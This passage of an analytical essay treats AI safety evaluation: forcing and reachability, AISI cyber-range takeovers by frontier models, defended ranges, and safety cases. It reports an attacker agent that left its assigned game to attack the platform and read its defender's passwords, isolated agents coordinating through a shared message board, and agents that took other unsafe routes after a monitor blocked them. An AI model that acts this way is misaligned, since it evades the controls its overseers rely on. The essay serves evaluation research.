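If an agent succeeds in all of twelve runs, the lower bound on its chance of success, at 95 percent confidence, is about 78 percent. If it fails in all of n runs, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls slowly as n grows. This bound is 95 percent after one failure and 26 percent after ten, and it takes 299 failures to bring it below 1 percent.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the setting stays the same. They don't cover other overseer policies, because twelve runs against one policy test the agent only against that policy.

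### A network without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

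AISI notes that The Last Ones range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. If nothing in the range depends on chance either, only the agent has choices, so existential reachability and forcing are the same claim. In that case, each of the three successes came from a strategy that forces a takeover in this range. But a forcing result carries over to a real network only if the test allows the environment every option it has in reality, and this range allowed it none. AISI similarly concludes that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

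The evaluators also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the result shows what it can do when directed to attack.

The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* summarises new AISI figures from a month later. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of progress, because two models with the same chance of success, near one half, would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts each.

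A second range shows how quickly a failed test result can become outdated. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

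Tests also limit computation, so as with bounded model checking, an agent that fails within the limit might still have reached D later. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a much harder cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It is closer to a real, well-kept network, with separate domains for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically protects individual machines. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber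 Security Centre helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the agents had to gain administrative control over the Windows machines in the research domain. They started with network access but no login details for the domain, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

| Model | Completed runs | Solved | 95% lower bound | Median time | Median cost |
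|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 78% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 76% | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower bound on the model's chance of success to about 66 percent. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. If it had ten attempts, for example, its chance of success could be as high as 26 percent, still far behind both newer models.

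GPT-5.6 Sol does well when nobody defends the network. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completes The Last Ones. An evaluator who had tested only this model on Zero Energy would have seen only failures and might have concluded that the network was secure, even though a route to D existed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra solved Zero Energy, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median.

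The protective software on Zero Energy's machines reacts to what an agent does, but it follows fixed rules, and no person or AI system monitored the network or responded to the attack. The agents therefore faced a fixed overseer. Their successes show that the tested protections don't prevent D and that at least two models can reliably get past them. These successes don't show whether the agents could have forced D against a security team that can cut off a machine or shut down an account. Such a team would give the overseer more options, as the right to suspend the agent does in version 2 of the key example. It would also have time to notice the attack, since a median run took 15 or 43 hours, but AISI didn't measure whether a team would notice.

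Other features of the test made the task easier than AISI had intended or than a real attacker would find it. Help Net Security lists several of them:

- A mistake in the configuration of a router let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.
- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.
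- One of the security features of Windows was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The machines lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.

The router mistake changes what the results establish, because reachability depends on the starting state. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, says that the agents in effect began from a position of "assumed compromise". Their successes therefore show that D is reachable from inside the outer defences, but not whether the same agents could have got inside on their own. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

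The test may also understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human adviser might improve them. We would expect existential evidence to set a floor, because more effort can uncover new routes but can't remove one that an agent has already used. But this floor applies only to the tested environment, and the success rate could be lower with a security team in place.

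The NCSC reads the results similarly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said they don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement goes beyond the test and depends on what the NCSC knows about the security of those networks.

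Results on other targets are less uniform. The commercial evaluator Irregular tests agents on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but solved none in the top category, Elite. The model also solved 20 of 22 smaller tasks "at least once". This is an existential measure, which can be high even if the agent fails most of the time. An average success rate better predicts the result of a single attempt.

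### The same networks with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent's attacks on the same simulated networks with and without another AI agent defending them. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, while the defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

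Two of the networks contain flags, hidden markers that prove the attacker reached a machine. Each session lasted 60 minutes. The researchers tried three arrangements: one defender on a single machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with full access to all the machines.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender on every machine | Central defender |
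|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

On the smaller network, this was a fall from 100 percent to 0. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the same fall on the larger network, but there the attacker found only two thirds of the flags even without opposition. The drop is still large, and defence could be cheap. On the larger network, a central defender using Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.31, while thirty separate defenders cost $63.

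A defender on one machine made little difference because the attacker could go around it. In the smaller network, the defender secured one of two equivalent web servers, and the attacker came in through the other. In attractor-search terms, the overseer had closed one arrow into the set and left another open. In the larger network, one placement ended with 21 flags, one more than without a defender. This probably reflects ordinary variation between runs, since a defender is unlikely to have helped the attacker.

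The paper reports a single result for each setting, so a zero doesn't rule out a high chance of success in another session. Thirty missed flags also aren't thirty independent failures, because an attacker that can't get into the network misses all of them.

The successful defenders also protected the larger network by making every server unreachable. An overseer that refuses every request prevents D in a similar way. The researchers counted only flags, so their figures don't show whether the company could still have used its servers.

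Two more realistic exercises, built for professional training, gave mixed results. Here the researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control of. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, a complete map of the network and the administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to discover the network itself.

| Exercise | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
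| Company | none, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | none, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | none, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | none, last session | 22 h 18 min | all 15 and one more |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
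| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In the company exercise, alias2-mini made no difference to the number of machines lost. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But it didn't change the passwords that mattered, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. Claude Opus 4.6 changed passwords, which slowed the attacker, but it neglected the monitoring system, through which the attacker regained access. The attacker took control of the domain in both sessions.

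The researchers credit the stronger defender with reducing the number of lost machines from 11 to 6. But the first undefended session also ended with 6 lost machines, because several workstations crashed. Since there was only one defended session and the two undefended ones differed this much, the longer time to compromise is better evidence of an effect than the number of lost machines.

In the military exercise, neither defender lost a machine, but for different reasons. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 detected the attacker within 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The other put its blocking rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. In that session, it was mainly the network's existing protections, including strong passwords, that stopped the attacker. An evaluator who saw only that no machines were lost would have credited both defenders with preventing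 D.

The comparison with the undefended case is also uneven. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions, and it controlled only firewalls after the first. The researchers ended each defended session in less than seven hours, after the attacker had stopped making progress.

When the defender blocked its way, the attacker sometimes went outside the game the researchers had set up and attacked the platform that ran the simulation, or the defender's own machine. In one early experiment, both agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included the administrators' passwords. The researchers then declared these targets out of bounds and moved the agents to separate machines. A formal model of the network would have had no arrows for such moves, so a proof that the defender can prevent D would not have covered them.

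An earlier stage of the same study, on a training network without defenders, produced both false negatives and false positives. Eight of ten runs with an older model ended with at most one flag out of 27 because connections dropped or tools froze, which had nothing to do with the network's security. Another agent reported 19 flags, but the researchers could confirm only 14, and the agent had relied partly on published solutions, which wouldn't exist for a private network.

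The researchers expect ranges with defenders to stay useful as models improve, because attacker and defender will both benefit from the same progress. They didn't test this, since every defended session used the same attacking model. They also acknowledge that their attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they are. The paper declares no competing interests, but the researchers' employers have a commercial interest in the outcome. All nine authors work either at Alias Robotics, which publishes the software that ran the agents and gave the smaller model its name, or at CYBER RANGES, which supplied the company and military exercises.

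Some of the same researchers had already set AI agents against each other. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Balassone and colleagues (2025) ran attackers and defenders at the same time in attack-and-defence contests, where teams protect their own machines while breaking into those of others. The experiment found no statistically significant difference between how well the agents attacked and defended. This doesn't show that they do both equally well, because a small contest can miss a real difference. The platform that hosted such contests has since closed, so nobody can repeat the experiment there.

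Tests with defenders fill in more columns of the imagined table, so they are more informative than tests against an empty network. The attacker's approach failed against a central defender on the smaller network, so that approach doesn't force D. Showing that the agent can't force D at all would require a defence that works against every attacking strategy, and these experiments tried only one attacking model.

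### What verification covers

Formal verification is meant to provide results about all runs, which testing can't do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of it exists for AI agents. It reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 about specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents based on language models.

Thirteen of the 38 use temporal logic, more than use any other formal method. The logics in question are mainly these:

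- **LTL**, linear temporal logic, describes a single run, for example "the agent never reads customer data before it has logged in".
- **CTL** is the logic of EF and AF.
- **STL**, signal temporal logic, describes measured quantities that change over time, such as a robot's distance from a wall.
- **PCTL** is a version of CTL with probabilities.

None of the four has an operator for expressing what one player can guarantee against another. Four other studies rely mainly on graphs or automata, four on mathematical proofs about programs, and one on a probabilistic model. Nine use informal methods, such as asking a second language model to judge a plan.

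The field's definition of its problem leaves out the environment. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and ask whether it satisfies a safety rule. A sequence is a single path, so approving it does not show what happens if the environment responds differently.

Two of the studies deal with several agents, but neither treats them as players or uses ATL or any other concept from game theory. One combines a group of robots into a single automaton and checks it with LTL. The other uses CTL to check a single finite-state machine in which the language model is a component that may produce any output.

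The missing player matters only when such a check fails. A pass means that no run reaches D, so nobody can force it. When the check fails, the tool reports a run to D, but the evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent could bring about that run alone or needed somebody else to make a mistake.

A passed check also means little if the system model or the rule being checked is wrong, and language models now often write both. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated written descriptions of planning problems into formal ones. Its output was well formed in 96.1 percent of cases but described the right problem in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. A verifier that works from a wrong description can correctly prove that D is unreachable in the system described, but the proof may not apply to the system actually used.

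Scale is another limit, since the model-checking studies in the review handle plans of roughly 5 to 30 actions. AgentProof, a tool that inspects an agent's fixed workflow before it runs, can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It found that 55 percent of 18 workflows broke a rule about human approval. But many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no fixed workflow to inspect.

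Developers use runtime monitors to check each of these agents' actions before the agent performs it. In one study of two small open-weight models that handled customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they tried other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer numbers. In many of the other tasks, the agents got stuck without causing harm. The result still shows the weakness of judging actions one at a time. A monitor that stops most direct moves to D may allow an action that leads to a state from which the agent can force D, such as the harmless-looking assignment to the backup machine in version 2. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study in one narrow domain.

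ProbGuard, the one probabilistic study in the review, uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one situation to the next, and warns when a violation becomes likely. It models the agent and its surroundings together as a random process. Its forecasts are useful as long as both keep behaving as they did in the recorded runs. That assumption fails when an opponent changes its tactics.

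The review may have missed relevant work. One person selected the studies, and when the researchers repeated their search, they found eleven suitable papers that weren't among the 38. One of the eleven, which appeared after the original search ended, translates ordinary language into formulas about strategies. The review also mentions ATL\*AS, the model checker that calculated how large a budget two automated defenders need against an attacker. That tool treats the two sides as players, but its attacker is a set of possible moves in a model, and no language model chooses among them.

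Dantas and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because agents can't see each other's internal reasoning, and ATL with partial information and perfect recall is undecidable. But the undecidability result concerns coalitions, and the basic case of one agent against one overseer is decidable. The larger practical difficulty is obtaining a graph of the network that includes everything the two sides can do.

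## Which notion should a capability evaluation use?

The right notion depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. To show that an agent is unable to reach the dangerous state D, the evaluator needs evidence that no path leads there, or at least none that this agent can find. To show that the safeguards are adequate, the evaluator needs evidence that the overseer's actual policy keeps the agent out of D. To warn that the agent could defeat any defence, the evaluator needs evidence that the agent has a forcing strategy. An evaluator who tests for one of these and reports another can make a system look much safer, or much more dangerous, than it is.

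### When no path exists

If no run reaches D, the evaluator doesn't need to know how good the overseer is. D stays unreachable even if reviewers get tired, company policy changes, or a stronger model replaces the agent, unless the change adds a transition to the graph.

An agent with general tools, however, has some path to almost any state. Suppose the agent in the key example can send email. An administrator who holds the key can read its messages and reply, so the graph contains a run in which the administrator sends it the key. The company could remove that run only by taking email away from the agent or taking the key away from everyone who reads its messages. For most useful agents, EF D will therefore be true no matter how good the oversight is.

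This makes EF D a poor measure for an agent in an ordinary office, but some settings deliberately limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, behind network perimeters that cut off the whole cluster. Such measures delete arrows from the graph, so they don't depend on an overseer choosing well. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside, because it doesn't assume that it has deleted every path, and it monitors the models so that it isn't relying on isolation alone.

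A search that does find paths is still useful, because each path shows whose cooperation or mistake the agent would need. In version 2 of the key example, every run from A0 to D includes a grant at O1 or an assignment at O2, so the company knows which two decisions to protect.

### What "can" means

Philosophers disagree about the same choice when they analyze the ordinary word "can". On the simplest account, people can do something if they do it in at least one possible situation that fits the relevant facts. Mandelkern (2024) calls this the existential theory in *Week 1*, a seminar handout. Schwarz describes a difficulty for it in *Ability and Possibility*. Maisy, who is in the same position as the agent at the keypad, wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. In some possible situation she happens to dial the right numbers, so the theory implies that she can open it.

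Anthony Kenny raised two well-known objections in the 1970s. One is that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once by luck, which hardly shows an ability to hit it. The other concerns a deck of cards, in an example that *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* quotes. Kenny can pick out a card that is either red or black. But if the cards lie face down, he can't pick out a red one on request, and he can't pick out a black one either. Mere possibility doesn't work this way, because it obeys the law

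◇(p ∨ q) → ◇p ∨ ◇q

If it is possible that the card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black.

Defining ability as forcing gives the answers Kenny wanted. Mark Brown's *On the Logic of Ability* (1988) analyses ability with two quantifiers: an agent can bring about a result if some available action produces it in every outcome the action might have. This is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ for a single step. Someone drawing a card can force it to be red or black, but can't force it to be red, because no draw is certain to produce a red card. Similarly, an agent may be able to force one of two dangerous states without being able to force either one in particular.

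The word "cannot" causes more trouble, because people take it to mean that something won't happen. As Mandelkern points out, it is natural to think both that ability requires control and that success proves ability, but these two ideas conflict. Someone who has just hit the bullseye by a fluke can fairly claim to have been able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds contradictory to say that a player is unable to hit the board on this throw but will hit it.

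The absence of a forcing strategy does not give that guarantee. In version 2, the agent cannot force D, but it gets the key if a careless overseer grants its request. An evaluator who reports this as "the agent cannot reach D" will mislead most readers. It would be clearer to write "the agent can reach D, but only if the overseer lets it".

Mandelkern favours an analysis based on conditionals, a kind of theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hypothetical. A simple version says that people can do something when they would succeed if they tried. This is close to what a capability test measures, since the evaluator tells the agent to aim for D and records what happens. But Kenny (1976), in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities*, warns that in standard logic "if she tries, she succeeds" is true whenever she doesn't try, so "one becomes omnipotent by never trying". An evaluator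 should likewise draw no conclusion about ability from a run in which the agent refused the task or held back.

### What forcing is good for

A forcing strategy is the strongest warning an evaluator can give. If the agent has one, better training for reviewers won't help, because no choice available to them keeps the agent out of the dangerous state. The company has to change the available options, as it did in version 2 when it gave the overseer the power to suspend. The warning also applies to larger systems that contain the modelled one, as Alur and colleagues note, provided the model included everything the environment can do.

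The lack of a forcing strategy is much weaker evidence than the existence of one, because the definition of forcing assumes a flawless opponent. By this definition, a burglar cannot force a way into a bank whose guard is asleep if the guard could have stayed awake and stopped the burglar. Real overseers miss things, and an agent that can try repeatedly may be almost certain to succeed eventually. An evaluator who uses forcing as the threshold for concern will therefore understate the risk. This problem doesn't affect positive findings, so evaluators should look for forcing strategies but shouldn't treat a failure to find one as evidence of safety.

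### Keeping D out with the actual overseer

A decision to deploy an agent depends mostly on the overseer the company actually has. Let y₀ be the policy that this overseer follows. The claim that it prevents D is:

∀x (agent, x)(overseer, y₀) G ¬D

No agent behaviour reaches D while the overseer follows y₀. This claim doesn't rely on skill the company's overseer lacks or count blunders the overseer never makes. Since x ranges over all strategies, the claim covers accidents and lucky guesses as well as deliberate attacks, whatever the agent wants and however clever it is.

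It fits into a chain with the other notions:

no path to D ⇒ the actual policy prevents D ⇒ some policy prevents D ⇒ the agent cannot force D

Only the last arrow can be reversed in general, and only in games where the players take turns and see everything, such as the key example.

The weak point is y₀, because reviewers may not follow the written rule. The rule may tell them to suspend every volunteer, but a reviewer in a hurry may assign the backup machine because it looks harmless. An agent that talks to its reviewers may also persuade them to act differently. A proof about the written rule then doesn't apply to the company's actual overseer.

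The company can reduce this problem by relying on fewer human choices. In version 2, software can block the grant at O1 and both assignments at O2. The proof then holds regardless of what the reviewers would have preferred, as long as the agent can't change the software. Where people must decide, the evaluator can report how many lapses it would take for the agent to reach the dangerous state. The result also needs an expiry date, because staff, rules and tools change.

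The evaluator should also check that the same policy leaves the useful task possible.

### What safety cases claim

Developers increasingly present such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish three arguments about a harm X:

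- **Inability:** the system can't do X, even without any safeguards.
- **Control:** the system can't do X, given the existing safeguards.
- **Trustworthiness:** even if the system can do X, it will consistently behave well and avoid it.

Control is the claim that the actual policy prevents D. Trustworthiness concerns what the agent will choose, so analyzing what the agent can reach doesn't establish that it is trustworthy.

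Inability is weaker than the absence of a path, because a particular model may fail to find a path that exists. If the company removed the power to refuse and suspend from version 2, the agent would get the key just by asking, and a developer could claim inability only for a model too weak to ask.

Goemans and colleagues use tests to support inability claims. They identify the easiest ways to cause harm, such as helping a non-expert find security holes in critical infrastructure, and choose tasks that stand in for them. They argue that if the system fails even these tasks, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. This inference is weak if a model's skills are uneven, because tasks that are easy for people may be hard for the model, and vice versa.

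A test without defenders suits an inability claim, which assumes no safeguards, but it can't support a claim about safeguards. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says that common hacking challenges rarely model good defensive monitoring, and that an agent's skill at avoiding detection is probably the first thing he would want to check.

| Claim | What must be true | What is enough to refute it |
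|---|---|---|
| Inability | this model doesn't reach D even without safeguards | one success without safeguards |
| Adequate safeguards | no agent behaviour reaches D under the actual policy | one success against that policy |
| A threat that survives resistance | one agent strategy reaches D against every policy | one policy that keeps every agent out |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments and later need others, because models would eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds. Later work follows this pattern. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an inability case and a separate control case that accounts for specific protective measures. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires systems with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize"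 the risk of severe harm before deployment.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work out such an argument in detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume that tests have already confirmed the dangerous capability, which rules out an inability case. Their main claim is that, given safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold. A red team plays the attackers and tries to get harmful answers out of the protected system. The developer estimates the risk by combining the time each member takes with an estimate of how much effort real attackers would make. This method suits safeguards that slow attackers down without stopping them all.

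The red team can try only a sample of the possible attacks, so the developer must also argue that its members are more competent than the attackers the case covers, who are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A favourable result therefore doesn't extend to experts. The case also assumes that the system can't cause this kind of harm except by helping novices along one specified route. This is an inability claim inside a safeguards case, and testing the safeguards on that route provides no evidence for it.

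An inability case can also contain a hidden claim about safeguards. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It argued that an AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to do this, and that the model lacked at least one of them. But an agent needs stealth only if somebody is watching. The argument relied on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so by the definitions of Goemans and colleagues it is closer to a control argument.

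That makes the details of the oversight essential, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the published case didn't specify which teams would use the model or what oversight would apply. The case also left unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, so the reviewers had neither the graph nor y₀, in the terms used here.

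The reviewers challenge the premise about humans with two accidents in which ordinary controls let through a single bad change. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but they put the cost of the CrowdStrike crash at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both cases are existential evidence, because they show that a path past ordinary oversight existed. They don't show that somebody who wanted such a result could have brought it about reliably. But a single path to severe harm is enough to refute a claim that such harm can't happen under ordinary oversight.

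Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more broadly, saying the cases often rest on developers having found nothing wrong at deployment. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

A safety case can include a threat that survives resistance, even though such a threat is an argument against safety. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail. A forcing strategy is a defeater that the overseer cannot remove by changing its policy.

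Safeguards have since become the main subject of debate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders also propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal does not specify how to enforce this.

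### Who counts as a helper

Every claim about forcing or prevention depends on which players cooperate with the agent. Suppose the company in version 2 lets a second AI agent decide at O2 whether to assign a machine or suspend the volunteer, while a human still decides at O1 and O3. None of the three players can force D alone. But the two agents can force it together, because the first can volunteer, the second can assign it the deployment machine, and the first can then copy the key, without the human having a move along the way.

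Testing players one at a time would miss this. Alur and colleagues make the general point that a combined system avoids D only if no component can bring D about alone, but that this condition isn't sufficient.

Separate accounts or machines are weak grounds for treating agents as independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated through a shared message board. OpenAI's containment tests now include attempts to contact isolated agents. Blocking messages may still not be enough, since copies of one model might choose matching plans without communicating.

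Later models can be helpers too. The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens the safety infrastructure and a successor exploits the weakness. The first model need not intend this, because staff who rely too heavily on AI may let the safeguards decay. An evaluator who analyzes each new model afresh should check that the starting state still has all the earlier protections.

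Whether the user counts as the agent or as part of the environment depends on the threat. In the misuse case of Clymer and colleagues, the user chooses how to attack, and the model's trained refusals are among the safeguards. The user is therefore the agent in the game, and the AI is part of the environment. If the worry is that the AI itself might aim for D, the AI is the agent and the user is part of the environment. The reviewers note that DeepMind's risk categories leave out combinations of misuse and misalignment. To cover these, the evaluator would put the user and the AI in one coalition.

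It is usually more accurate to model a careless reviewer as a policy that sometimes fails than as a member of the agent's coalition, because the reviewer doesn't plan anything with the agent. Putting the reviewer in the coalition turns the question back into EF D. An employee whom the agent can bribe or persuade does belong in the coalition, at least in a cautious analysis, because they may act on the agent's instructions.

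A workable rule is to include in the coalition every player whose independence the evaluator can't support with evidence. If this larger coalition can't force D, then none of its members can force D alone.

### Four checks in order

An evaluator can apply the notions in sequence, starting with the plain path searches. Suppose the overseer in version 2 refuses every open request, assigns every volunteer to the backup machine, and moves the agent to the deployment machine when the agent reports a fault.

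| Check | Answer in version 2 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does any path lead to D? | yes: A0, O1, D | the evaluator has to examine the overseer |
| 2. Does any path get past the actual overseer? | yes: A0, O2, A2, O3, A1, D | the present safeguards are inadequate |
| 3. Does any overseer policy prevent D? | yes: refuse at O1 and suspend at O2 | new instructions are enough to prevent D |
| 4. Can the agent force D? | no | the agent depends on the overseer's choices |

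If the first answer is no, the evaluator can stop, because all the other safety claims follow. If the second is no, the current policy prevents D, and the evaluator only needs to examine how reliably the overseer follows it. The choice of coalition affects the last three checks but not the first, where everyone can cooperate.

After the company adopts the preventing policy, the evaluator repeats the second check. The only runs left from A0 go through O1 or O2 to S, so no path to D remains. But the overseer now suspends every volunteer, so no maintenance gets done. If the company needs maintenance, it has to change the design, for example by removing the readable key file from the deployment machine, which deletes the arrow from A1 to D. The overseer can then assign either machine, as long as it refuses open requests at O1 and answers fault reports by moving the agent instead of sending the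 key. EF D is still true, since the overseer could grant a request, but the company now has a policy that prevents D and allows maintenance.

In version 1, the third check finds no preventing policy and the fourth finds a forcing strategy. In any determined game, the evaluator needs only one of these checks. In other games, there may be neither a preventing policy nor a forcing strategy, so the evaluator needs to estimate the agent's chance of success.

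### Can anyone trust the model?

All four checks need a graph, and critics can fairly object that nobody has a trustworthy one for a learned agent in an open environment. Dantas and colleagues found no approach to verifying such agents that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and useful, though they gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures the company's earlier evaluations had missed.

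The game notions largely avoid the part of the objection that concerns the agent. A check for prevention considers every strategy, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict what a neural network will do. The evaluator only needs to know which actions the agent can take and what they can lead to.

The environment remains a serious problem because an incomplete list of actions can leave out a dangerous path. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which they can list and test, and novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring, a promise to revise the safety case and a response plan. Feakins and colleagues object that their template gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks but doesn't argue how the evidence supports the claim. The objection is reasonable, since monitoring may reveal a new path only after somebody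 has used it.

Errors in the graph affect some results more than others. If the evaluator leaves out something the agent can do, D may look unreachable or preventable when it isn't, whereas leaving out something the overseer can do may make the agent seem able to force D when it can't. When the search finds a path, the evaluator can often test it by repeating its steps on a copy of the real system. No single test can confirm that no path exists, so that claim depends on the graph being complete.

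Developers can also change the environment to fit the evaluator's model of it. They can cut off the internet, limit privileges and block particular moves in software, so that the evaluator has fewer effects to foresee. This works better for a training cluster than for an assistant with email and a browser. For that assistant, a claim that D is unreachable or preventable will still depend on a list of actions that is probably incomplete.

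The four questions can still guide testing when there is no usable graph. An evaluator can first run the agent with the safeguards off and people willing to help it, then have a red team attack the safeguards the company uses. If the attacks succeed, the company can let its best defenders change the policy and respond freely. If the agent still reaches D, the company has no tested policy that keeps it out, though this doesn't prove that the agent can force D.
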